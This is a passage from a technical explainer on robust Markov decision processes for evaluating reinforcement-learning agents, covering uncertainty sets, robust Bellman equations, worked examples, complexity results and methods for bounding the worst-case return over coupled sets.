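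They tested reshaped regions on five standard problems and measured the loss, which is the gap between the guaranteed return and the best return in the average model, as a fraction of that best return. With Bayesian regions, the loss fell from 0.60 to 0.25 on RiverSwim, a six-state benchmark, and from 0.77 to 0.12 on a pole-balancing task, but only from 0.97 to 0.90 on an inventory problem. On average (geometric mean), the loss shrank by a factor of 2.8 with Bayesian regions and 1.6 with frequentist ones. These gains come from both a tighter bound and a better policy, because the method also re-optimises the agent. An evaluator whose agent is already finished gets only the tighter bound and should expect a smaller gain. In the frequentist version, the evaluator must also use separate data to choose the region's shape and to set its size. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement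 Learning* (2024) shows that even Bayesian regions with the smallest span can be larger than necessary.

### When the set is too small

Giving the adversary more freedom doesn't make up for models missing from the set. Suppose that in the two-stage job, where the agent requests one package from each mirror, the log shows 6 of 12 packages on mirror A. The 95% Hoeffding interval for p runs from 0.11 to 0.89, while error bars of one standard error run only from 0.36 to 0.64. If the evaluator uses the smaller set, a per-step adversary can't push the chance of success below 0.36 at either stage, so the evaluator reports a worst case of 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13. That figure is unsound because an environment with p fixed at 0.11, which is within the Hoeffding interval, gives 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.10.

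The smallest possible set contains only the nominal model, so no adversary can do any harm. Petrik and Russell included this option in their tests. It came closest to the true returns on average but offered no meaningful safety guarantee. Their Hoeffding regions carried a milder version of the same risk because they treated any transition absent from the data as impossible. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 observations, and that outcome may be the one that causes the run to fail.

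More data can make these regions worse if the environment changes, because they all assume that the observed transitions come from one fixed set of probabilities. Suppose p is 0.1 on some days and 0.9 on others, and a log of 1,000 packages covers both kinds of day equally. The overall frequency is 0.5, and Hoeffding's interval is a narrow 0.46 to 0.54. A per-step adversary restricted to that interval can't push the two-stage job's success probability below 0.21, but if p switches from 0.1 to 0.9 between the two requests, the job succeeds with probability 0.01. The interval accurately estimates the average p, but a per-step adversary needs the range over which p varies, which sorting the log by day would show.

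## Computing the worst case when states are independent

Once the evaluator has an uncertainty set, they look for the model in it that gives the agent the lowest return. Trying every model is rarely practical. If each of 20 states has two candidate sets of transitions and any combination is possible, there are 2^20 models, or about a million. With a rectangular set, the adversary doesn't have to try them all, because it can choose the worst transitions one state at a time.

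### The adversary's own decision process

Grand-Clément turns the search for a memoryless agent's worst model into an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states, in which the adversary makes the decisions. The adversary's actions in state s are the choices of transition probabilities out of s that the uncertainty set allows, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. A memoryless policy for the adversary therefore specifies transition probabilities for every state. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, every combination of these choices is a possible model, so the adversary's best policy is the agent's worst model. This can fail for a coupled set, because the adversary's best policy may combine choices that the set doesn't allow together.

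Standard results about Markov decision processes now apply to the adversary. One adversary policy is best from every starting state, so an evaluator who changes the starting state doesn't need to find a new worst model. The adversary also gains nothing by randomising, so there is always a worst model that uses only the extreme points of each state's set. General uncertainty sets don't guarantee either property.

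### The robust Bellman equations

Let v(s) be the agent's worst-case value when the run starts in state s, and let π(s, a) be the probability that the agent takes action a there. If the set is s-rectangular, these values satisfy

v(s) = min over P(s) in 𝒫(s) of Σₐ π(s, a) Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

where 𝒫(s) contains the allowed transitions out of s. If the set is sa-rectangular, the adversary minimises separately for each action, so the minimum moves inside the sum over actions:

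v(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) · min over P(s, a) in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

Both are worst-case versions of the Bellman equation, which gives a state's value as the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

The position of the minimum matters only for agents that randomise, but it can change how they rank against other agents. Suppose a task lasts one step, and the estimated chance of success is 0.7 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 2. An sa-rectangular adversary may lower each chance by 0.3, while an s-rectangular one has a total reduction of 0.3 to divide between the actions. An agent that always takes action 1 succeeds with probability 0.4 against either adversary. An agent that tosses a coin does worse than this against the sa-rectangular adversary, succeeding with probability ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.30. It does better against the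 s-rectangular adversary, with probability 0.6 − ½ × 0.3 = 0.45, because a reduction to either action takes effect only half the time.

The equations have v on both sides, so the evaluator solves them by repetition:

1. Start with the same value in every state, namely the lowest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. This is 0 if the lowest reward is 0.
2. For each state, find the allowed transitions that make the right-hand side smallest, using the current values.
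3. Replace all the values with these minima.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then average them over the starting states.

The rule that turns one list of values into the next is the robust Bellman operator for this agent, written T.

### Finding the worst transitions in an L1 ball

Step 2 is itself a minimisation, but for the L1 regions of the previous section it can be solved by sorting. The evaluator scores each next state as r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) and sorts the states by score. Starting from the estimated probabilities, the adversary then moves probability from the highest-scoring states to the lowest-scoring one until it has moved half the radius, as in the earlier example with four next states.

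The adversary does the most damage by moving probability from the next state with the highest score to the one with the lowest, because moving a small amount of probability lowers the expected score by that amount times the difference between the two states' scores. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the same values v determine the ranking of successors for every state, so one sort per round is enough for the whole model.

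The procedure for intervals is similar. The adversary first gives every next state its lower limit. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the worst state and filling each state to its upper limit before moving to the next.

When several actions share one L1 budget, as in an s-rectangular set, the adversary multiplies each difference in scores by π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and starts with the largest product. It does this because moving probability under an action matters only when the agent takes that action. If the agent takes one action 90% of the time, the adversary will usually use most of the budget on that action.

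### Three rounds by hand

Suppose an agent looks after a web service that is "running", "repairing" or "degraded", and always does the same thing in each state. The evaluator has estimated these transition probabilities:

| From | To running | To repairing | To degraded | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Repairing | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Degraded | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

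Each row has an L1 radius of 0.2, so the adversary may move up to 0.1 of the probability mass in each state. The discount factor is 0.9.

All values start at 0, so the first round simply gives the rewards: 1, 0 and 0.2. In the second round, "running" has the highest value and "repairing" the lowest, so the adversary moves 0.1 from the first to the second in every row. The row for "running" becomes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and its new value is

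1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 1.65

After this round, "degraded" has the lowest value. It pays a little at each step but is hard to leave, while a repair usually leads back to a running service. In the third round the adversary therefore moves the 0.1 to "degraded" instead, and the value of "running" rises to

1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 1.65 + 0.1 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.34) = 2.15

| Round | Running | Repairing | Degraded | Adversary moves probability to |
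|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | (no effect) |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.56 | 0.34 | Repairing |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.05 | 0.53 | Degraded |
| Limit | 5.12 | 4.02 | 2.96 | Degraded |

The adversary keeps the same target in all later rounds. An agent that starts with a running service has a worst-case value of 5.12, compared with 7.07 under the nominal model.

### Why the rounds converge, and when to stop

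Suppose two lists of values differ by at most d in any state. Under any one model, the right-hand sides of the Bellman equation then differ by at most γd, because each is a fixed reward plus γ times an average of the values. Taking the minimum over models can't widen this gap, so each application of T shrinks the largest difference between the two lists to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated application therefore converges to the same solution from any starting point. After t rounds, the error is at most γ^t times the initial error.

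The starting values in step 1 also ensure that every round gives a sound figure. If some values in a list rise and none fall, applying T can't produce a lower result in any state, so the values climb from round to round without ever passing the solution. Stopping the example after three rounds gives 2.15, which is far too low but sound. Starting from values that are too high has the opposite effect, so stopping early gives an unsound figure.

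The experiments in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) use a version of the algorithm that approaches the solution from below and above at once and stops when the two lists are close enough. In the web-service example, no return can exceed 10, and starting from 10 gives 9.44 after three rounds. The gap between the two lists is multiplied by exactly 0.9 each round, so it takes 66 rounds to get below 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an upper limit of 100, it would take 917 rounds.

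Policy iteration usually needs far fewer rounds. The evaluator picks a model, solves a set of linear equations for the agent's exact values under it, lets the adversary choose its best transitions against those values, and repeats with the new model. In the example, the nominal model gives values of 7.07, 5.97 and 4.90. The adversary moves probability from "running" to "degraded", and the resulting model gives 5.12, 4.02 and 2.96. These values rank the states in the same order as before, so the adversary's best transitions stay the same and the calculation ends after one change of model. Grand-Clément proves that the error falls by at least a factor of γ per round here too, but each round takes more computation.

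### An adversary that changes its choice at every step

The adversary in these equations fixes the transitions out of each state before the run. For a memoryless agent, Grand-Clément's equivalence theorem, discussed earlier, means that the worst-case value is the same against an adversary that remembers the whole run and chooses again at every step.

The theorem holds for any closed and bounded uncertainty set 𝒫. The evaluator solves the equations for the s-rectangular extension of 𝒫 if the adversary sees only the current state, and for the sa-rectangular extension if the adversary also sees the action.

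This is partly because an adversary that chooses one step at a time uses only the transitions out of the agent's current state. Links between that state and others don't affect the adversary, so at each step it has the same options as an adversary with the rectangular extension.

The rest of the argument shows that memory doesn't help the adversary. Let v be the solution of the robust Bellman equations for the extension. Whatever the adversary picks in state s, the agent's expected reward for that step plus γ times the expected v of the next state is at least v(s), since v(s) is the minimum of this sum. Applying this inequality at each of the first t steps shows that the expected discounted rewards from those steps, plus γ^t times the expected v of the state then reached, add up to at least v at the start. The last term vanishes as t grows, so no adversary can push the expected return below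 v, even with memory. An adversary that always uses the minimising transitions for the current state achieves exactly v without memory.

In the web-service example, the worst-case return of 5.12 is therefore valid even if the transition probabilities drift, switch or respond to earlier events, provided that each row stays within its L1 ball at every step. The calculation also produces an explicit worst-case model, so the evaluator can check the result by running the agent in that model. If the average return is far from 5.12, there is a mistake in the code or the agent isn't memoryless.

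The argument requires that the run has no fixed end, or that the same state at different steps counts as different states. In a run of exactly t steps without an end bonus, the worst-case value is the result of round t, and the adversary may do better by changing its target as the end approaches. Over three steps, its best strategy is to push the service towards "degraded" at first and towards "repairing" at the last transition, when only the next reward counts. This lowers the return to 2.15, compared with 2.16 under the worst fixed model.

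The theorem also requires the adversary to see the current state. If it must choose before seeing the state and the uncertainty is coupled, as with the router that sends requests to two servers, a changing adversary can do more harm than any fixed model in 𝒫, but not everything the rectangular extension allows. For this case, Grand-Clément assigns values to beliefs instead of states, where a belief is a probability distribution over the states the agent might be in. The Bellman equation still has a unique solution, but there are infinitely many beliefs even with only two states.

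### How much computation it takes

Repetition gives an approximate answer, and the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Suilen and Pérez prove that computing the exact worst-case value for a memoryless agent that doesn't randomise is in P, meaning that the time needed grows only polynomially with the length of the input, however close γ is to 1. Their result applies to sa-rectangular sets in which linear inequalities describe the region for each state and action, such as intervals and L1 balls.

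The proof writes the problem as a single linear program that makes the values v(s) as large as possible without letting any of them exceed the right-hand side of the Bellman equation under any allowed transitions. Because infinitely many transitions are allowed, the program has infinitely many constraints, but linear programming duality replaces those for each state with a small number of constraints on extra variables. The same construction works for an agent that randomises with known probabilities, and for s-rectangular sets, because the constraints remain linear once the agent's probabilities are fixed.

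A harder question is whether any agent can guarantee a return of at least κ. Evaluators may need to ask this when they set a pass mark, since they learn nothing about an agent from its failing a mark that no agent could reach. For sa-rectangular sets, Suilen and Pérez prove that this threshold problem is in NP, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly even if finding one is slow. The proposed solution can be a memoryless policy without randomisation, since some policy of that kind is always optimal.

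For s-rectangular sets, the best policy may have to randomise, and Grand-Clément points out that the probabilities it needs can be irrational, so it may be impossible to write down an exact solution and check it. Suilen and Pérez instead express the problem as a statement about real numbers. Known methods for deciding such statements put the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though they may take exponential time. Both results are upper limits, so the problems could turn out to be easier.

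A polynomial-time method would still be a major result, because it would also solve parity games in polynomial time. In a parity game, two players move a token around a graph of numbered positions forever, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that keeps recurring is odd or even. Suilen and Pérez call it a long-standing open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can determine who wins. Earlier work converted parity games into games with discounted rewards, and Suilen and Pérez convert those into robust decision processes by letting the adversary choose freely among the possible next states. The difficulty lies in searching for a good agent, so an evaluator who already has a finished agent can avoid it.

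*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) speeds up the search for the best guarantee when all the actions in a state share one budget. The method guesses a value β for the state and computes the smallest change to each action's estimated transitions that would bring that action's expected value down to β. If these changes add up to no more than the budget, the adversary can hold any agent to β; otherwise, some agent can guarantee a higher value. The method then repeatedly halves the range of guesses to find the best guarantee.

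In the one-step task with estimates of 0.7 and 0.5 and a shared reduction budget of 0.3, β = 0.45 requires reductions of 0.25 and 0.05, which add up to the full budget. No agent can guarantee more than 0.45, so the coin-tosser is the best agent against this adversary.

With S states and A actions, one round of the ordinary Bellman update takes time proportional to AS². For weighted L1 budgets, in which errors in some transitions use up more of the adversary's budget than errors in others, Ho and colleagues' method takes AS² log S, ignoring a factor for the desired accuracy. The best earlier method took AS³ log S. Budgets based on squared differences require more time, at AS³.

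Memory can be as much of a constraint as time. Suilen and Pérez tested policy iteration and value iteration (repeated application of the Bellman operator, in the version that also optimises the agent) on robust processes built from a grid game called Frozen Lake. With 10,000 states, value iteration took 5,298 seconds and policy iteration took 392. With 160,000 states, value iteration reached the two-hour limit, and policy iteration ran out of memory during its first evaluation, which requires solving one very large linear program. Value iteration solves many small programs instead. If an evaluator uses L1 balls or intervals, each small program reduces to a sort, so value iteration should compare much better than it did in this test.

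### What goes wrong without rectangularity

The same algorithm still converges on a coupled set, since the argument about shrinking gaps doesn't rely on rectangularity. But step 2 treats each state separately, so the result is the worst case over the rectangular extension. That result may be conservative, and the algorithm doesn't report an error when the set is coupled.

This method is called dynamic programming. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that, among closed, bounded and convex sets, only rectangular ones let it give the exact worst case for every memoryless agent on every task.

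Dynamic programming can give the wrong worst case when the uncertainty set couples the states, as in the two-stage job. The first request succeeds with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose the run is equally likely to start at either stage, a success earns 1, and γ = 0, so only the first reward counts. The expected return is ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p. Dynamic programming minimises each stage separately and gives 0.1, which no single p can produce.

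Every coupled convex set has a counterexample of this kind. Its rectangular extension contains a combination of transitions that is not in the set, and because the set is convex, some choice of rewards makes that combination strictly worse than anything in the set. If γ = 0 and the agent's actions and the starting state are both drawn uniformly at random, dynamic programming then gives a value lower than any model in the set can produce.

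The theorem covers all agents and rewards together, so it doesn't rule out an exact figure for a particular agent on a particular task. The evaluator can check for this by seeing whether the minimising transitions fit together in one possible model. Sets that aren't convex can also be exceptions. Grand-Clément and colleagues describe a process with two states and one action in which a model is a pair of probabilities, and the possible models are the four corners of a square and its centre. This set isn't rectangular, because it lacks combinations such as a corner's first probability with the centre's second. Dynamic programming is still exact, because the centre is never worse than all four corners. However, a list of models qualifies as an exception only if filling in all the averages between them produces a rectangular set. Replacing the range of p in the two-stage job with a list of three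 values doesn't help, since filling in the averages restores the line.

A more useful exception arises when rewards don't depend on the next state. In the router example, the reward for staying on the same server does depend on it, and no single probability x of routing to server 0 is worst on both servers. If the agent instead earns 1 for each step that begins on server 0 and nothing for steps that begin on server 1, the adversary does the most harm by sending it to server 1 from either server. So x = 0 is worst everywhere, and dynamic programming is exact. Factor models, in which a few shared causes drive many transitions, generalise this case.

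This exception saves computation but doesn't make the figure less pessimistic. Where dynamic programming is exact for a coupled set, the set has the same worst case as its rectangular extension. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that such sets may describe the uncertainty more faithfully but don't change the assessment of the agent. An evaluator who wants the figure to reflect the links between states, which raise it from 0.01 to 0.09 in the two-stage job, needs another method. The theorem doesn't rule out approximations or algorithms that exploit the structure of a particular set, although the general problem is NP-hard.

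## Bounding the worst case when one model holds for the whole run

When one model holds for the whole run, no known method computes the worst case quickly for every coupled set. In practice, evaluators can compute a range that must contain the worst case and narrow it enough to decide about the agent.

### Why the exact value is hard to compute

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of one-way links that visits every point exactly once and then returns to the start. Deciding whether a network contains one is NP-hard. Adapting a proof by Joel Goh and co-authors, Grand-Clément shows that a fast method for computing worst cases over coupled sets would also solve this problem.

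The proof turns a network with |V| points into a decision process. Each point becomes a state, and the agent has only one action, so the adversary makes all the choices. The run starts in a home state. The agent earns 1 for every step that begins there and nothing elsewhere, so the adversary tries to keep it away from home. Transitions must follow the links of the network, and the probabilities out of each state must add up to 1. The probabilities into each state must also add up to 1, so the adversary can't choose each state's transitions independently.

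Suppose four states form a ring, 0→1→2→3→0, with state 0 as home and two extra links, 1→0 and 3→2. State 1 leads to state 2 with probability q and home with probability 1 − q. The incoming probabilities of state 2 add up to 1 only if state 3 leads back to state 2 with probability 1 − q, and therefore home with probability q. For γ = 0.9, the return is 5.26 at q = 0, where the agent alternates between states 0 and 1. It falls to 3.13 at q = 0.5 and 2.91 at q = 1, where the agent goes round the ring. An adversary with the rectangular extension could use q = 1 in state 1 and q = 0 in state 3, which traps the agent between states 2 and 3 and cuts the return to 1.

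The lowest possible value here, 2.91, is 1/(1 − 0.9⁴). In any network the return is at least 1/(1 − γ^|V|), and the adversary can reach that value only if a Hamiltonian cycle exists:

1. Let τ be the number of steps until the agent is next at home. Because the incoming probabilities add up to 1, the agent spends equal time, in the long run, in every state it can reach. The average of τ is therefore the number of those states, which is at most |V|. In the small network it is 4 for every q above 0.
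2. The process starts afresh at each visit home, so the return is 1/(1 − E[γ^τ]).
3. For a given average of τ, E[γ^τ] is smallest when τ never varies. The return therefore equals 1/(1 − γ^|V|) only if every trip home takes exactly |V| steps. This is why q = 0.5 is worse for the adversary than q = 1, although the average trip is equally long.
4. If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary sends the agent round it and reaches the value. Conversely, a theorem by Birkhoff says that any allowed model is an average of allowed models without randomness, in which every state has one successor and one predecessor. Following one of these from home traces a cycle. If it were shorter than |V|, the agent would sometimes get home early, so the cycle must visit every state.

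The worst case is therefore as low as 1/(1 − γ^|V|) exactly when the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. With 20 states and a link between every pair, there are about 10¹⁷ possible round trips that visit every state once. A method for finding one doesn't have to try them all, but every known method takes exponential time on some networks.

Sharing even one distribution causes the same difficulty. Suppose the router from the earlier example serves many servers, some pairs of which are incompatible. A request earns 0 if it moves the agent between incompatible servers and 1 otherwise. Grand-Clément's second reduction implies that the worst fixed router can spread requests evenly over the largest group of mutually incompatible servers. If that group has k members, each request has probability 1/k of staying on the same server and earning 1. With γ = 0.5 and no reward for the first request, the worst-case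 return is exactly 1/k. Finding the largest such group is the clique problem, which is also NP-hard.

The clique version also rules out efficient approximation. The only possible answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so with n servers, an estimate with an error below 1/(2n²) would be enough to determine k. Unless P = NP, no method can keep the error within any chosen limit in time that grows polynomially with both the number of states and the inverse of that limit.

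### A range that contains the worst case

Two easy calculations bracket the worst case. The return under any single possible model is an upper bound, because the worst case is the minimum return over all possible models. The worst case over the rectangular extension is a lower bound. In the two-stage job, trying p = 0.9 gives 0.09 and the extension gives 0.01, so the worst case lies between 0.01 and 0.09.

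Only the lower bound is a guarantee, since an untried model may be worse than any the evaluator has tried.

The upper bound can still settle a decision. If the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.10, the model p = 0.9 is enough to fail it, and no further computation is needed. If the pass mark is 0.005, the lower bound is enough to pass it. For pass marks between the two bounds, the evaluator has to narrow the range. Finding a more damaging model lowers the upper bound, and using a smaller set that still covers every possible model raises the lower bound.

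### Splitting the parameter range

If the evaluator splits the range of p at 0.5 and analyses each half separately, the adversary can no longer combine p = 0.1 at stage one with p = 0.9 at stage two. In the lower half, p runs from 0.1 to 0.5, and the rectangular worst case uses 0.1 at stage one and 0.5 at stage two, which gives a success probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The upper half gives the same probability, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

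The smaller of the two halves' lower bounds is a valid lower bound for the whole range, because the true p lies in one of the halves and cannot produce less than that half's bound. Dividing the range further raises the bound, because the copies of p can differ less within a shorter piece. With N equal pieces, the lower bound is 0.09 − 0.08/N.

The router is a harder test because its worst case lies strictly inside the range of x. On each piece of that range, the evaluator solves the robust Bellman equations with a separate x for each server.

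| Equal pieces | Lower bound, two-stage job | Lower bound, router |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 3.10 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 3.88 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 4.38 |
| True worst case | 0.09 | 4.99 |

Trying only the two extreme routers gives an upper bound of 9. The lower bound is 4.38, and a gap this wide means either that the pieces are too coarse or that a worse router remains to be found. Trying x = 0.5 lowers the upper bound to 5.00, which closes most of the gap.

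In probabilistic model checking, the field that develops software for verifying systems with random behaviour, this method is called parameter lifting. The software describes transition probabilities as formulas in named parameters. It gives each state its own copy of every parameter, solves the resulting rectangular problem, and splits the parameter ranges where the answer is still undecided. If the formulas are linear in each parameter, only the ends of each copy's range matter, so the adversary has finitely many choices in each state.

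Most pieces need no further work once the evaluator has a good upper bound on the worst case. With four pieces in the two-stage job, the middle two have lower bounds of 0.15. Neither can contain the worst case, which is at most 0.09, so only the outer two need splitting. Repeating this brings the bounds within 0.001 of each other after 27 small calculations, compared with 128 if the whole range were divided into equally fine pieces.

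The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of shared parameters. Cutting each range into eight gives 8 pieces for one parameter, 32,768 for five and more than a billion for ten. Discarding pieces helps, but the hardness results mean that it can't always help enough. The evaluator should therefore split only where it matters:

- A parameter that affects a single state never needs splitting, because it has only one copy.
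- A parameter whose increase always hurts the agent, or always helps it, can stay at its worst end. If the agent requests both packages from mirror A, the adversary wants a low p at both stages.
- For the remaining parameters, the adversary's solution shows which copies disagree most, and those are the natural ones to split next.

Splitting also gives up some protection against changes in p. The original figure of 0.01 holds however p moves within its range between requests. The figure of 0.07 from four pieces holds if p moves within one piece, say from 0.1 to 0.3, but not if p crosses into another.

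### Bounds that vary with the parameter

A different kind of lower bound keeps the coupling. Instead of one number per state, the evaluator looks for a function w(s, x) that stays below the value of state s for every possible x. It is enough to check that, for each x, w satisfies the Bellman equation as an inequality under that same x:

w(s, x) ≤ expected reward for the next step + γ × expected w(s′, x)

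Repeatedly applying the Bellman operator for model x can then only raise w, and the result converges to the agent's true value under x. The lowest value of w at the starting state, over all x, is therefore a lower bound on the agent's worst-case value.

For the router, the functions 4.53 + 0.86x on server 0 and 4.53 + 0.86(1 − x) on server 1 pass this check for every x from 0 to 1. The return is therefore at least 4.53, a better bound than the 4.38 from eight pieces. In the two-stage job, the constant 0.09 at stage one and the function 1 − p at stage two give the exact answer without splitting.

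Wiesemann and colleagues build a scheme of this kind using functions that are linear in the parameters. Li and colleagues point out that it is accurate only for small uncertainty sets, since values usually depend on the parameters nonlinearly. Verifying the inequality for all parameter values is also difficult when there are many parameters, and using simpler sufficient conditions loses some accuracy. An evaluator can combine the two approaches by splitting the range first and then fitting linear functions on each piece.

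### Listing scenarios

Sometimes the evaluator can list the few models that might be true. A supplier may ship one of three software versions, or, as in the vessel example, the water may be still or have one of four currents. The evaluator then computes the agent's return under each model and reports the lowest. For a memoryless agent, this requires solving one set of linear equations per model, so even a thousand models are manageable. The result is exact no matter how strongly the states are coupled.

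Finding a good agent doesn't become easy in the same way. Grand-Clément notes that even maximising the average of an agent's returns under two known models is NP-hard.

Checking only a list of values from a continuous range gives an upper bound on the worst-case return. To get a lower bound, the evaluator also needs a limit on how fast the return changes between listed values. In the two-stage job, the slope of p(1 − p) is at most 0.8 in size, and every p is within 0.1 of a listed value (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9). The return can therefore fall at most 0.08 below the lowest listed return, 0.09, which gives a lower bound of 0.01. This is no better than the bound from the rectangular extension over the whole range, whereas splitting the range into four pieces and applying the extension to each gives 0.07.

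When there are many parameters, the evaluator can use a random list of models to make a probabilistic claim instead. Suppose the evaluator has a Bayesian distribution over models, draws 59 models from it and reports the lowest of their returns. With 95% confidence, models with still lower returns have a total probability of at most 5%. If their probability were higher, the chance that all 59 draws missed them would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%. Reducing the 5% to 1% at the same confidence takes 299 draws. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which makes the method attractive when splitting won't work. But this doesn't limit how badly the agent does in the remaining models, so the lowest return isn't a sound bound in the strict sense.

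### Searching for a damaging model

Finding the worst model by random draws is slow, but gradients can direct the search. Li and colleagues derive a formula for how the agent's value changes when the adversary makes one transition from a given state and action slightly more likely. The formula multiplies the discounted frequency of that state-action pair by the expected return after the transition. If a parameter affects several transitions, their contributions add up, so the gradient can still be computed when transitions are coupled.

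In the two-stage job, raising p makes stage one more likely to succeed, which increases the job's success probability at rate 1 − p. It also makes stage two less likely to succeed, which reduces that probability at rate p, because the agent reaches stage two with probability p. The slope is therefore (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Suppose the range of p is now 0.1 to 0.8. A search that starts at p = 0.6 and always moves downhill ends at p = 0.8, where the job succeeds with probability 0.16. It misses the minimum of 0.09 at p = 0.1 because the success probability first rises as p falls from 0.6.

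To escape such traps, Li and colleagues use projected Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each step. With one parameter, the update is

new p = the allowed value nearest to p − η × slope + √(2η/β) × z

where η is the step size, z is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution and β controls the noise. After many small steps, the chance of being near a given p is roughly proportional to exp(−β × return), so the search spends most of its time near the most damaging models if β is large.

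A large β also makes the search slow. With β = 10, the density at p = 0.1 is only twice the density at p = 0.8. With β = 100, it is about 1,100 times as high, which is what the evaluator wants. But a search that starts near 0.8 must cross p = 0.5 to reach 0.1, and the density at 0.5 is about 8,100 times lower than at 0.8.

Li and colleagues prove that, with enough steps, the expected return of the final model comes within any ε of the true worst case. The number of steps in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of parameters and faster than 1/ε⁴ as ε shrinks, which is consistent with the hardness results. The guarantee is also hard to use as a certificate, because it contains constants whose values the theorem doesn't give, so an evaluator can't calculate when to stop. It also concerns an average over the noise, so it gives a much weaker bound for a single search. If the expected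 error is 0.01, the actual error is below 0.2 with probability 95%.

Their faster method is deterministic. In each round it replaces the return by its linear approximation at the current model, finds the model in the set that minimises this approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. Minimising a linear function over a convex set is usually easy even when the set couples the states. The method stops when the linear approximation promises an improvement of no more than ε, which takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². In the example with the trap at p = 0.8, it can still stop there, but Li and colleagues limit the possible error:

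true worst case ≥ return found − D(2ε + N)

N measures how far the set is from being rectangular. It is the largest extra reduction in the linear approximation that an adversary could achieve by choosing from the rectangular extension instead of the original set. D is the largest ratio between the discounted frequencies with which the agent visits the same state under two models in the extension. The theorem requires that the agent can reach every state from every other under every model in the extension.

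For an evaluator, this limit adds nothing to the rectangular bound. The difference in return between two models is a sum over states, where each term is the state's visit frequency times the effect of changing its transitions. D covers any change in the frequencies, and N covers everything the adversary could gain by choosing each state's transitions separately. The limit therefore applies to the worst model in the whole extension, so the guaranteed figure can't be higher than the extension's worst case, which dynamic programming computes directly. The method can still lower the upper end of the range by finding damaging models quickly, especially when run from several starting points.

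### Sets with one overall error budget

Kumar and colleagues study coupled sets with a simpler shape. Their set contains every model within a total distance ρ of the nominal model. The distance can be any Lp norm, such as L2, the square root of the sum of all squared differences in transition probabilities. The states are coupled because all their errors count toward ρ, so a large error in one state limits how large the errors in the others can be.

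Suppose first that the adversary has already divided the budget, with an amount b(s, a) for each state and action. What remains is an sa-rectangular problem, and its solution has a striking form when rewards don't depend on the next state. The adversary shifts probability in the same direction k everywhere, away from next states with high values and towards those with low ones. Only the size of the shift, b(s, a), differs. To find the worst model in the whole set, the adversary therefore needs only the best b and k, instead of every transition probability separately. Kumar and colleagues show that the agent's loss compared with the nominal model is

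loss = γ (k · v)(d · b) / (1 + γ k · u)

where v lists the nominal values of the states and d the discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. u is the discounted amount of budget that the agent can expect to meet from each state onwards, and the dots stand for sums of products. The adversary gains by spending the budget where the agent goes often (a large d · b) and by steering it away from valuable states (a large k · v). It also gains by steering the agent towards states where more of the budget is waiting, which makes k · u negative and the denominator smaller.

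The evaluator can find the largest loss by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For each guess λ, the evaluator checks whether any b and k produce a loss of at least λ. Multiplying out the denominator reduces this check to finding how far a certain matrix can stretch a vector b of length at most ρ. Kumar and colleagues require the entries of b to be non-negative, and for the L2 norm they approximate the solution to this step using eigenvectors. If the approximation misses the b that maximizes the loss, the computed loss is too small, and the reported worst case is higher than the true one and so isn't a valid bound.

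For the L2 norm, the evaluator can avoid the approximation by allowing b to have negative entries. A negative entry reverses the direction of the shift for that state and action, but the resulting model is still within distance ρ of the nominal one, so it can't produce a loss greater than the true maximum. The largest stretch is then the matrix's largest singular value, which standard software computes quickly and accurately. For the L1 norm, the adversary does best by using the whole budget on one state and action, moving probability from one next state to another. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are 80 state-action pairs and 380 ordered pairs of next states, so the evaluator has 80 × 380 = 30,400 models to try.

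These fast methods don't contradict the hardness theorem of Wiesemann and colleagues, which rules out only a fast method that works for all convex sets, assuming P ≠ NP. Kumar and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their sets because its proof encodes a puzzle in many separate linear constraints, whereas their sets have a single budget. This argument shows only that one proof of hardness fails for their sets, and another might succeed. For the L2 and L1 norms, however, the calculations above show that the problem is tractable, since they find the worst case in polynomial time.

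However, the methods depend on Kumar and colleagues' assumption that ρ is small enough for every model within that distance to have valid probabilities. This assumption removes much of what makes other coupled sets hard. A transition with a nominal probability of 0 violates it for any positive ρ, because some models in the set would give that transition a negative probability. The Hamiltonian-cycle proof relies on forbidden transitions, so it can't produce a set that meets the assumption. Many realistic tasks also have forbidden transitions, such as from "delivered" to "missing" in the package task, so they violate it too. Keeping these transitions at 0 would make the possible directions differ between states, and the adversary could no longer use a single k.

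The condition is hard to meet even when every transition is possible. With 20 states, some next state has a nominal probability of at most 0.05, which limits ρ to about 0.051 for the whole model under the L2 norm. If there are 4 actions and all next states are equally likely, the typical estimation error of the whole model falls to that level only after about 29,000 observations of each state-action pair, or 2.3 million in total.

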